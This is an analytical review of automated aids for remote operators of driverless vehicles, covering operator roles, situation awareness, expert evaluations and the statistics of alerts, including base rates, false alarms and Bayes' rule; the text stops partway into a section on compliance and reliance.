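# Automated decision support for remote operators of driverless vehicles

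## What remote operators do and why they might need automated help

A driverless vehicle has an automated driving system that performs the whole driving task within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers built it for. The system sometimes reaches the edge of that domain or encounters a scene it cannot interpret. It may classify exhaust smoke as a solid obstacle, or fail to distinguish people who are about to move out of the road from people who have gathered round a casualty. A remote operator, who monitors, assists or drives the vehicle over a network, then has to resolve the situation, usually from a desk with several screens. The safety engineer Phil Koopman observes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company running crewless vehicles on public roads has remote operators in some form.

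An automated aid is software that directs a remote operator's attention, interprets the scene or proposes an action. It can alert the operator to the vehicle that needs attention. It can also remove irrelevant camera images from the display, summarise what happened before a stop, or show where other road users are likely to go. An operator driving remotely can receive advice on speed or steering, and one helping a stopped vehicle can receive a ready-made route to approve.

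### Monitoring, assisting and driving

In remote monitoring, the operator watches one or more vehicles to notice which need help, without acting on their driving. In remote assistance, the operator gives a vehicle information, permission or a path while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the operator's input, not by the equipment the operator uses. A driving system senses its surroundings, plans a movement and then carries out the plan through its controllers and actuators. Input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. In their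 example, a vehicle has stopped for a shadow it mistook for an obstacle. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals might "drive" over the shadow on the screen, but this is still assistance if the vehicle treats the input only as confirmation that the way is clear and then continues under its own control.

The distinction matters for safety because a vehicle receiving assistance can still check the operator's input, replan or refuse. But if the operator approves entry into an area the vehicle had treated as blocked, the vehicle may disregard an object it had correctly detected, and its collision avoidance is no longer dependable. A mistaken approval can therefore cause harm even though the operator never touches the controls. Shi and colleagues hold that the operator must watch continuously after approving entry.

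Researchers disagree on how many roles remote operators have. Shi and colleagues include monitoring in the other two roles because, they argue, people monitor well only when they know what they are looking for. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) add remote intervention, which covers brief actions such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a vehicle to continue or sounding the horn. Aids for monitoring still deserve separate treatment, because a person watching several vehicles for signs of trouble needs different help from someone working on one vehicle that has already stopped.

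### One assistance request, from stop to release

Wolf and colleagues describe the operator's work with a state diagram, which shows the conditions a vehicle can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. They based the diagram on earlier literature and regular meetings with specialists in remote operation, vehicle manufacture, fleet operation and mobile communications. They say it still needs to be validated in trials in real operation, but it gives a usable picture of the operator's work cycle.

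Suppose a delivery van is blocking a driverless shuttle's lane. No remote operator has been watching the shuttle. Its position and status go to a fleet manager, who oversees the whole fleet but does not make safety-critical driving decisions. The shuttle's system cannot compute a valid path past the van, so it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a stable stop intended to keep the risk of a crash low. It then sends an assistance request to a remote operator.

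Automated aids can help before an operator responds to a vehicle. Software can compare data from all the vehicles and raise an alert about one that is behaving oddly but has not requested help. When several requests arrive together, software can also rank them.

An operator now connects to the shuttle and must work out from video, vehicle data and a map why it has stopped. A display could help here by outlining the van, showing the cause of the stop or replaying the seconds before it.

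If the van has driven off, the operator can release the shuttle to continue on its own path. If the shuttle has a defect or has been in a collision, the operator deactivates the driving system, and a field operator travels to the vehicle. If the van is still there but the road is otherwise passable, the operator has to specify what Wolf and colleagues call an alternative manoeuvre, either by assisting the shuttle or by driving it. Software can suggest which of these forms of control suits the situation and can also propose the manoeuvre.

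Software can also help the operator carry out the manoeuvre. An operator assisting the shuttle might click a few points on the screen, which software joins into a path. If the operator is driving it, the vehicle can show a suggested path in the camera picture, and the operator follows it by hand, departing from it where necessary. Shi and colleagues also describe a controller on the vehicle that can block steering inputs likely to cause a collision. If the attempt fails, perhaps because the network is poor, the shuttle stays where it is and the operator has to try something else.

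Once past the van, the shuttle drives automatically again. The operator watches until satisfied and then ends the connection. An alert could still be useful, for example if the shuttle leaves the approved path after the operator has turned to another vehicle.

Wolf and colleagues do not specify how quickly an operator must respond. This affects how an aid should be judged, because saving ten seconds may help little when the shuttle is stopped in a bus bay but a great deal when it is stopped across a junction.

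### Why the operator's position is difficult

The case for giving remote operators automated aids starts from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley defined these three levels in the 1980s. A driver might notice a cyclist (perception), realise that the cyclist is in the vehicle's blind spot (comprehension) and expect the cyclist to swing out round a parked car (prediction).

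Drivers build up situation awareness as they drive, but a remote operator joins a scene without having driven there. In her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Royal Holloway, University of London, 2022), Mutzenich argues that existing accounts of situation awareness need revising because they assume a person who is in the environment and has been accumulating knowledge of it. She cites work by Lu and colleagues in which people who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

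Operators seem to gain awareness faster when they know why the vehicle stopped. Mutzenich also reports field trials from 2004, in which Scholtz and colleagues timed operators of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. The operators took about 29 seconds to gain awareness when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and about 162 seconds when it could give no cause. The difference supports using displays that explain a stop, but it may overstate their benefit, because the problems a vehicle can identify are probably also easier for a person to understand. The trials also used early off-road vehicles, so the results may not apply to a robotaxi on a mapped street.

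Cameras give weaker cues to depth than direct sight, and the operator can lose track of where they are pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned a robot's camera to one side to inspect something, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd. A remote operator also cannot feel acceleration, the slope of the road or the drag of a wet surface. Mutzenich suggests that people who share none of the physical danger may perceive less risk.

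Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. At 50 kilometres an hour a vehicle travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a remote driver looking at a picture three tenths of a second old sees the vehicle more than four metres behind its true position. In the *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"*, published by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Baumann, Bengler and colleagues (2023) point out that an operator can advise a vehicle by exchanging small amounts of data, whereas continuous remote driving with high-resolution video needs a much faster and more stable connection with much more capacity.

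Operators may also switch between vehicles and have to rebuild their awareness each time. Wolf and colleagues, following earlier work by Dix and colleagues, assign the fleet and the individual vehicle to separate people because one person cannot build up awareness of a single scene while overseeing everything else. Small fleets may be unable to divide the work this way. An operator who receives few requests in a shift may instead lose vigilance.

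Giving remote operators more information may not help them understand a scene. Mutzenich tested the effect of adding a rear-view picture to the forward camera view. Participants watched driving videos with and without the rear view, and with and without sound, then answered questions about each scene. They showed worse awareness when the rear view was present. The study used recorded videos, so it does not show how a trained operator would use the same picture during a live request. The finding suggests, however, that an aid may help more by selecting information than by adding it, and that designers should test even additions that seem useful.

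### Four stages at which automation can help

"Automated help" ranges from a flashing border around a video to a vehicle that chooses its own detour. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the field its usual way of separating these cases. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they divide a task into gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argue that designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages roughly follow how people process information, from perception through working memory and decision to response.

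| Stage | Aid for a remote operator | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An alert picks out one vehicle; a display shows only the relevant cameras | Work out what is wrong and what to do |
| Interpreting information | A display names the cause of a stop or predicts where a pedestrian will walk | Judge whether the interpretation is right, then decide |
| Choosing an action | Advice to slow down; a suggested route or manoeuvre | Accept, change or reject the proposal |
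| Carrying out the action | The vehicle drives an approved path; a controller limits unsafe steering | Watch, and step in if necessary |

Some aids fit more than one row. An alert that reads "vehicle 12 has stopped" gathers information, while "vehicle 12 has stopped for a parked van" also interprets it. Remote assistance automates the last stage by definition, because the vehicle's own system does the driving. A remote driver carries out the action by hand, however much advice the software gives.

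The further down the table an aid sits, the more of the operator's reasoning it can replace. An operator who receives only an alert still has to look at the scene to learn anything, while one who receives a complete route can press "approve" without looking. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge automation mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They start from the idea that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. For example, an operator with a route-suggesting aid checks plans instead of making them.

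### How experiments measure whether an aid helps

Workload, the mental effort and time pressure a task imposes, is commonly measured with the NASA-TLX. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version they also compare the scales in pairs, 15 comparisons in all, and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. With ratings *r* from 0 to 100 and weights *w* equal to the number of times a person chose each scale, the score is

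W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings without weighting them. An aid that cut mental demand by 30 points and changed nothing else would then lower the overall score by only 5, so the separate scales are often worth more attention than the total.

Situation awareness tests usually follow a "freeze and probe" method. The experimenter stops the simulation or video, blanks the screen and asks what was there, what it meant and what was about to happen. Mutzenich wrote such questions for remote driving videos. In one analysis, she counted an answer as correct only if the participant had given it with high confidence, which removes some of the lucky guesses. She found that the answers grouped into four underlying themes: the surroundings, coming hazards, driving actions and other road users.

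Fixed questions test only what the researcher thought to ask, so Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, had ten people watch eight driving videos and describe in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. Their descriptions can be used to list things that observers notice, but ten people are too few to set norms for good performance.

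Researchers also can't freeze the scene on a public road. In *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, Linkov and Vanžura (2021) recommend probes for closed circuits, and eye tracking or observer ratings for real traffic. They also recommend asking specifically about things a driver normally feels, such as speed and the slope of the road. Eye tracking records where an operator looked, but an operator can look at a cyclist without noticing them.

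Usability scores measure how easy and agreeable people find a system. The System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire, converts answers to ten statements into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. High scores suggest that operators could learn and tolerate an aid, but do not show that the aid was right.

Task time and errors measure performance more directly, provided that the researcher defines them. Time may run from the assistance request to the operator's first action or to the vehicle's release. "Fewer errors" can mean different things in different experiments, because an error may be a collision, a wrong choice of route, a failure to notice a vehicle in trouble, or an unnecessary intervention.

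Lower workload is the easiest of these results to misread. If an aid proposes the right route 95 times in 100, an operator who approves every proposal without looking will find the job undemanding but send five vehicles the wrong way. A colleague who checks each proposal, catches four of the five bad ones and rejects none of the good ones will make only one error, but will take longer and report more effort. The first operator will therefore score better on the NASA-TLX and on task time. Researchers call the first operator's habit overtrust, which means relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants.

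Reducing workload can still help, because it can leave the operator with more attention for the next request, and tired people make mistakes. But a lower workload score can mean that the aid made some effort unnecessary or that the operator skipped checks they should have done. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the operator's decisions and include some cases in which the aid is wrong.

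### Whether people should have these jobs at all

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue that much research and many business plans rest on the optimistic assumption that a remote operator can easily replace the safety driver inside the vehicle. Some commercial models have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. The researchers see a widening gap between what is commercially desirable and what is appropriate for people to do, because remote work degrades situation awareness, raises workload and leaves less capacity for timely intervention. They want the industry to ask under what conditions it should operate vehicles remotely, rather than whether it can. They think some remote roles merit further development, while others should be limited or avoided.

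The review by Bogg and colleagues is a long, peer-reviewed synthesis of existing research, funded by the British innovation agency Innovate UK. It does not test any particular aid, but its argument applies directly to aids. If a job requires more attention than people can give, software that makes it feel manageable may preserve a job that should not exist. A company can also use the effort an aid saves to give each operator more vehicles. The workload then returns to its earlier level, and the operator can no longer manage without the aid.

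Koopman regards the industry's talk of remote assistance as a way of avoiding accountability for having removed safety drivers too early. Better screens and alerts would not address his objection, which concerns who is responsible for the vehicle and when it was ready to run without a driver.

Supporters of decision aids can accept much of this, but the difficulties vary by role. Latency that would be dangerous for someone steering through traffic matters much less to someone approving a route for a stationary vehicle, and an operator dealing with one stopped shuttle does not have to divide attention among 30. Leaving the operator without help is often no better, because a vehicle stopped in a live lane is a hazard until somebody moves it, and an unaided operator may take longer to understand the scene.

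The defender can also cite research from the reviewers' own university, Coventry. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, in *Highways News*, reports a Coventry-led study which found that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles at once. In the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, Stewart Birrell, one of the review's four authors, defends that number as efficient without being overwhelming. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), by Birrell and Bogg, another of the four, gives more direct evidence that an aid can improve at least one part of the job. It found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in a remote monitoring task.

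That evidence supports aids within a limited role, and anyone who uses it to defend them must accept that limit. Evidence that an alert helps a person watch five vehicles does not show that the same person could watch 30 with the same alert.

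## How experts rate automated aids

Few experiments have tested automated aids, so designers have relied heavily on experts, including academics, engineers, control-centre staff and professional remote drivers. An interviewer may ask these experts what information an operator needs, whether a screen is easy to use, or whether an aid would lead operators to better decisions. An expert who answers favourably about information or usability may never have considered decisions, but the answer is easily mistaken for evidence about them.

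### A Delphi study of remote operation

The Delphi method surveys experts in several rounds. Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The researcher then sends the group an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a senior figure has less chance to sway the others than in a meeting. The method suits subjects with little experimental data. Razavi (2025) used it for that reason to study remote operation in thesis work at Tampere University in Finland, described in the presentation *Remote Operation Centre For Automated Vehicles*.

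Razavi invited 60 experts. Thirty-one answered a 54-question survey in the first round, and 21 answered a 21-question survey in the second. Fifteen of the 31 were academics, eight were managers, and eight were consultants, engineers or other technical staff. The 31 had about ten years' experience on average, and 22 of them had worked on a remote operation project. Razavi did not list working remote operators as a separate group.

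The experts rated the maturity of remote operation at 5.4 on a nine-level scale, between validation and demonstration in a relevant environment. That seems low, because companies already run crewless vehicles on public roads with support from remote operators. The experts may have been thinking of remote driving, which places heavier demands on the network.

Razavi's slides list decision support among seven key features of an effective interface. The full entry reads "360° Visibility & Decision Support: Provide multisensory feedback for full situational awareness." The slides give no score for it, so readers cannot tell whether the experts thought it essential or merely desirable, or how much they disagreed. The entry also combines decision support with all-round vision, and its explanation covers only sensory feedback, which helps an operator gather information. An expert could endorse it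 because they want more cameras, yet have no opinion on software that suggests a route. The slides also list emergency alerts, an adaptive interface and "smart information management", again without scores.

Ten of the first-round experts did not answer the second round. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to drop out, the group would seem to converge even if nobody had changed their mind. Delphi panels do not always converge. When Hopkins and Schwanen used the method to ask how fast vehicle automation would spread, the experts disagreed considerably, and the researchers treated all their findings as exploratory because they had trouble recruiting participants.

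### What operators need to know

Designers need to know which situations will make a vehicle request help. For *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts from car companies, start-ups and universities, with an average of 20.3 years of experience. The researchers sorted the answers into eight categories. Road obstacles were mentioned 40 times, infrastructure problems such as broken traffic lights 35 times, and technical faults 32 times. Weather, interactions with people, the road surface, complex traffic and traffic rules were each mentioned 11 to 22 times. A journal article, *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (2024), presents the interview findings as a basis for designing future interfaces.

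The counts reflect what experts thought of in an interview, which may differ from what happens most often on the road. Official records would be a better guide to frequency, but they rarely describe the scene in detail. California collects reports of disengagements, which occur when an automated driving system stops driving. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, point out that researchers can only partly reconstruct specific scenes from these reports. Interviews are a reasonable way to fill that gap. A team in Munich also interviewed nine experts while designing a display that changes with the phase of the operator's work.

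Tener and Lanir's interviews give less support to any particular aid. In brainstorming sessions, the researchers and their design team used the scenarios to draw up nearly 40 commands, such as "change lane" and "continue slowly". They also reviewed the interfaces of 24 teleoperation companies and decided that operators should be able to select options suggested by AI. The designers proposed this solution to problems raised in the interviews and left its evaluation for later. For *Guiding, Not Driving* (2025), 14 domain experts tried a command-based interface, but their judgments were about its acceptance and usability.

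People who already drive remotely can say more precisely what they miss. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four drivers for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful.

The one lorry driver Hardin and colleagues interviewed wanted an alert when the vehicle starts to roll, because the movement is hard to see on a camera picture. One interviewee thought augmented reality should be a top priority for developers. Overlays on the camera picture could, for example, show how the vehicle is likely to accelerate and brake. Another suggestion was software that detects emergency vehicles. Drivers disagreed about sound from the vehicle, which three found useful.

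These requests are good evidence that operators lack some information they need, but weaker evidence that a given aid would supply it, since the drivers were mostly describing things they would like to have. All of them also did remote driving, so their wishes may not apply to someone who approves routes for stationary vehicles.

### Whether an interface is usable

*Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) describes a usability study of a seven-screen control desk for driverless shuttles. The participants were 12 men who worked in German public transport control centres. They tested a click-dummy, a set of mocked-up screens that respond to some clicks but are not connected to a vehicle. Because of the pandemic, they used it through an online meeting. They worked through three problems: a steering fault, a possible obstacle in front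 of a sensor, and a suitcase in the doorway.

The desk had several automated aids. One display listed incoming disturbance notices. When the operator opened a notice, one window listed the steps for resolving the problem and another listed the conditions to check before releasing the shuttle. Participants rated the display of notices 4.92, the window of steps 4.67 and the checklist 4.17 on a scale from 1 ("not useful at all") to 5 ("very useful").

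Those scores are weaker support for the aids than they seem, because the participants rated nearly everything close to the top of the scale. The average for all features was 4.57, and the display of upcoming stops on the map screen scored 5.00. This left little room to distinguish an aid from ordinary information. Kettwich and colleagues had no second interface for comparison, so they tested whether each score exceeded the midpoint of 3. Experienced staff who thought the desk was sensible would readily rate its features above that.

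The complaints are more informative. When asked what was missing, three of the 12 wanted the desk to rank disturbances by urgency, and they rated this 5.00 out of 5 for importance. A typical comment was that passengers' emergency calls should have priority. Three people wanted visual highlighting of new notices (4.67), and two wanted a sound (4.50). Only the people who raised a point rated its importance, so the 5.00 comes from three people. But control-centre staff deal with competing messages every day, so their wish for ranked alerts is credible. Their answers don't show how well software would rank the alerts, or what would happen to an urgent call that it placed near the bottom.

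The questionnaires gave mixed results for the desk as a whole. Usability averaged 5.51 out of 7, and workload was low, between 3.47 and 6.04 on a scale from 1 to 21. Self-rated situation awareness was moderate, between 2.98 and 3.18 out of 5. Kettwich and colleagues thought this might be explained by the crude state of the prototype, which had still images in place of video.

They also thought the low workload could be a drawback, since people with too little to do lose vigilance, and suggested that each operator could take on more shuttles. Critics of remote operation worry about this use of the saved effort. Testing three problems on a click-dummy provides too little evidence to decide how many vehicles one person can handle.

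*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports a more realistic test of a later prototype from the same line of work. In the test, 34 people worked through typical requests in a simulation. All had the professional background that German law requires of a Technical Supervisor, the legal role that a remote operator fills in Germany. They too rated the workplace favourably for usability and acceptance. The larger sample provides stronger evidence that qualified staff would find such a workplace agreeable, but the ratings provide little evidence about the decisions they would make there.

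### Whether an aid would improve decisions

Giving operators the information they are said to need does not guarantee better decisions, and experts do not always agree on what operators need. Razavi lists all-round visibility as a key feature, but Kettwich and colleagues doubted that a 360-degree view would improve situation awareness much and preferred cameras that the operator can adjust. Mutzenich's rear-view experiment supports their doubt, since awareness was worse with the extra view.

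At a workshop at the Technical University of Munich, Brecht and colleagues asked eight experts to compare six ways of operating a vehicle remotely, which comes closer to asking whether aids help. The experts watched simulated recordings of five scenes: a false obstacle in a one-way street, unmapped roadworks, a badly parked car at a junction, a double-parked vehicle beside a solid centre line, and a left turn across busy traffic. After each scene they scored every method from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the researchers converted the scores into rankings.

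Four of the methods can be compared in pairs. In direct control the operator steers the vehicle, and shared control adds software that overrides unsafe inputs. The second pair is waypoint guidance, in which the operator marks points for the vehicle to follow, and collaborative planning, in which the vehicle suggests paths and the operator chooses one. The difference in ratings within each pair gives a rough idea of what the experts thought the software adds.

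| Criterion (1 = best of six methods) | Direct control | Shared control | Waypoint guidance | Collaborative planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Risk if the operator makes a mistake | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Robustness to a poor network | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Mental demand | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Controllability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The experts expected both kinds of software to save time and effort, but they ranked both aided methods lower for controllability. Brecht and colleagues define controllability as how well the operator can assess how critical a situation is, then select and carry out suitable countermeasures. Of the five criteria, it is the closest to the quality of the operator's decisions. The experts explained the lower rankings by saying that an operator assisting a vehicle generally cannot change an input after sending it, but this is equally true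 of waypoint guidance, which ranked two places above collaborative planning. The rankings do not measure how large the gaps were.

The experts rated collaborative planning best for risk, reasoning that an operator who does less has fewer chances to err. The risk criterion covers mistakes by the operator, such as clicking the wrong item, but not a bad path that the vehicle suggests and the operator accepts. The workshop also assumed that all parts of the driving system were working, which is optimistic for a vehicle that has just stopped because it could not handle a situation.

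The expected time savings also depend on the assumption that the operator can disconnect as soon as the vehicle has its instruction. If the operator has to keep watching, as Shi and colleagues require after some approvals, the savings would be smaller.

The experts' preferences also depended on the scene. They ranked path suggestions joint first for passing the double-parked vehicle, but preferred that the operator mark the waypoints in the roadworks and at the busy left turn. This seems sensible, because a vehicle that cannot make out the lanes is unlikely to suggest a good path through them.

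Brecht and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, which allow a rough check on the experts' judgement. The experts thought that shared control would make operators' mistakes less dangerous than direct control would, and experiments had found fewer collisions under shared control. They expected operators to find it less mentally demanding to correct what the vehicle perceives than to drive it, and an experiment had found the same. But they ranked direct control as slower than every other method, including trajectory guidance, in which the operator draws the vehicle's path. In the only experiment that compared these two, a simulation, trajectory guidance was slower.

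The check has limits. The experts may already have known the studies they agreed with, and the simulation timed only the drive along a course, while the workshop counted everything from request to release. Collaborative planning could not be checked because the review found no experiment comparing it with another method. The experts had also seen it only in schematic form.

Overtrust is especially hard to study by asking people, because someone who accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it usually does not know it was wrong. The same problem applies to missed hazards. The drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed felt that their camera views and alerts were good enough for detecting stressful situations, but they could judge only by the situations they had noticed. Their companies log near misses and debrief after each one. Those logs, together with recordings of the drives, would be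 a better source on what the drivers overlooked.

Expert opinion deserves more weight where people get quick and repeated feedback. A remote driver soon learns that a rolling lorry is hard to spot, because the lorry moves and someone has to stop it. Few experts can have had similar experience with an aid that suggests routes and is usually right but occasionally wrong.

### Who the experts work for

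Three of the eight experts at the Munich workshop worked for companies that provide teleoperation or had founded one. The organisers also had a stake. They recommended that developers build shared control, collaborative planning and a method for correcting the vehicle's perception, and members of their institute had published work on all three. The ranking may still be right, since the institute had also worked on trajectory guidance, which came last. But the organisers chose the criteria and explained the methods to the panel, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat the workshop.

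The other studies have similar ties. Tener and Lanir thank the companies DriveU and Cognata for their collaboration, and they took the scenes for their prototype from Cognata's simulation. Kettwich and colleagues evaluated a desk they had designed themselves. Hardin and colleagues approached 35 people and received 16 completed questionnaires. Despite a promise of anonymity, some drivers hesitated to join a study that might reflect badly on teleoperation, and some worried that a single accident could damage their company and the whole industry. The people most critical of the job may therefore be missing from the sample.

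It is harder to know whether these interests make opinions about aids more or less favorable. A company that hopes to have one person supervise 30 vehicles, as in the commercial models that *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* questions, has a reason to believe that software will make this possible. Employees may want an aid because their work is tiring, or resist it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the Oxford interviews, the discussion of attention tracking included both a possible benefit, that it could tell a driver when to take a break, and a concern about feeling monitored.

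Researchers could ask outsiders to run the evaluation and include some wrong suggestions, to see whether experts who like the product also catch its errors. This would work better than excluding everyone with a commercial interest, which would remove most of the people who have done the work.

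## Alerts that tell the operator which vehicle needs attention

Few evaluations show what people do when an aid fails, but Bogg and Birrell's experiment at Coventry tested what they do when an alert is missing. They asked people to watch several simulated vehicles and, at a few stops, left out an alert that normally appeared. People intervened more often, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more vehicles that needed help. Knowing how software produces an alert, and why even a sensitive one is often wrong, helps in interpreting that result.

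### From a stopped vehicle to an alert

Alert software measures a signal, such as how long a vehicle has been stationary, and alerts the operator when that signal reaches a threshold, such as ten seconds. The alert may be a coloured border, a sound or a sentence giving the cause of the stop.

The length of time a vehicle has been stationary is a crude sign that it needs help, because vehicles also stop at red lights and to pick up passengers. Google's patent *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition*, by Fairfield and Herbach (2015), describes a more selective method. The vehicle checks that its speed is at or below a threshold and that it has not detected a traffic signal. It then identifies a cause for the low speed and starts a timer whose length depends on that cause. If the cause is still present when the timer runs out, the vehicle sends a signal that it is stuck.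 A designer could, for example, allow two minutes for an unloading van but only ten seconds for a fallen tree.

This works only if the vehicle identifies the cause correctly, and some vehicles stop because they cannot. Under the patent's first claim, a vehicle that has detected a traffic signal never starts the timer, so it would need a separate rule to alert the operator if it got stuck at a green light.

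Software can also assess what a vehicle is about to do. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each vehicle sends a data centre a compact description of the road, the other road users and its own planned path. The description is about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for a set of camera images. A language model explains the scene in words and scores the plan's urgency from 0 (safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger). The operator's screen could then list the vehicles by score, since the German control-centre staff wanted notices ranked by urgency.

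The model took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 61 metres in that time, so the score would come too late to help prevent many imminent collisions. It could still warn an operator early that a vehicle was heading into a blocked street.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on recorded scenes, without operators. They created bad plans by replacing the human driver's path with one from a different kind of manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Real planning failures may look different and be harder to recognise.

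### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a vehicle needs help, an alert is a hit and the absence of one is a miss. An alert for a vehicle that does not need help is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of vehicles needing help that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of vehicles not needing help that trigger one.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A 30-second threshold will prevent many of the alerts that a 10-second threshold would trigger at ordinary red lights, but it will also leave a blocked vehicle unreported for longer. Designers need a better signal to reduce both kinds of error.

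*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested two thresholds for an aircraft collision alert. Each pilot monitored 80 approaching aircraft per session block, 46 of them on course to come too close.

| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correctly silent | 24 | 18 |
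| Hit rate | 78% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate | 29% | 47% |

Both versions were correct for 60 of 80 aircraft, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either as 75% accurate, even though the first missed more than twice as many conflicts as the second.

Designers usually prefer a lower alarm threshold because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach and says this is why almost all safety-related workplaces have so many false alarms.

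Peng and colleagues also treated underestimating urgency as a worse error than overestimating it. They counted an urgency score as a failure if it was any lower than the score people had approved, or more than two points higher. By that measure, their model failed on 12.1% of the test cases, while a general-purpose model given the same information as text failed on 15.1%. They caution against treating this as a controlled comparison, because the two models had been adapted to the task in different ways.

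The measure also does not show whether the software ranks vehicles correctly. Suppose one vehicle should score 8 and does, while another should score 7 but scores 9. Neither score counts as a failure, yet the less urgent vehicle goes to the top of the operator's list.

### Why most alerts for a rare problem are false

An operator who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is that the vehicle really needs help. That depends on the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all stops at which a vehicle needs help. Bayes' rule combines them:

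P(needs help, given an alert) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

A hypothetical fleet makes 10,000 stops, 100 of which need an operator. Its alert has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it goes off at 95 of the 100 stops that need an operator and at 990 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts, or about 9%, are genuine.

The following invented cases show the effect of changing the threshold or the base rate.

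| Invented case | Stops needing help | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timer | 1% | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Longer timer | 1% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Short timer, frequent problems | 10% | 95% | 10% | 51% |

The longer timer makes each alert more likely to be right but misses 20 vehicles in trouble instead of five. The alert in the last row is exactly as good as the one in the first, and looks far more trustworthy only because more vehicles need help. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They pointed out that, because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were never going to happen.

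Alerts can be useful even when most of them are false. In the first invented case, the operator examines 1,085 stops instead of 10,000 and finds 95 of the 100 vehicles in trouble. The other 990 stops are false alarms, which would take two and three-quarter hours to dismiss at ten seconds each.

The base rate also affects how far an experiment applies to a real service. Researchers have to make problems frequent so that participants have something to do during a 15-minute trial. In the Coventry experiment, each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt intervention about once every ten minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles. At the Coventry rate, each agent would face more than four such situations a minute. Problems on the road must therefore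 be much rarer, so a larger share of alerts would be false even if the hit and false-alarm rates were the same.

Bayes' rule gives an average, but many vehicles can have problems at the same time. Waymo's vehicles may request a confirmation check at traffic signals that have lost power, according to a company statement quoted in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In a power cut, many vehicles could send that request within minutes. The commentary also describes robotaxis blocking one another and notes that an operator might have to free particular vehicles first to clear the jam. Software that scores each vehicle separately would not identify which ones to free first.

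### What people do with imperfect alerts

Compliance with an alert system means acting when an alert goes off, and reliance means assuming that all is well when the system is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, because people learn that most alerts are not worth attention, while misses tend to reduce reliance.

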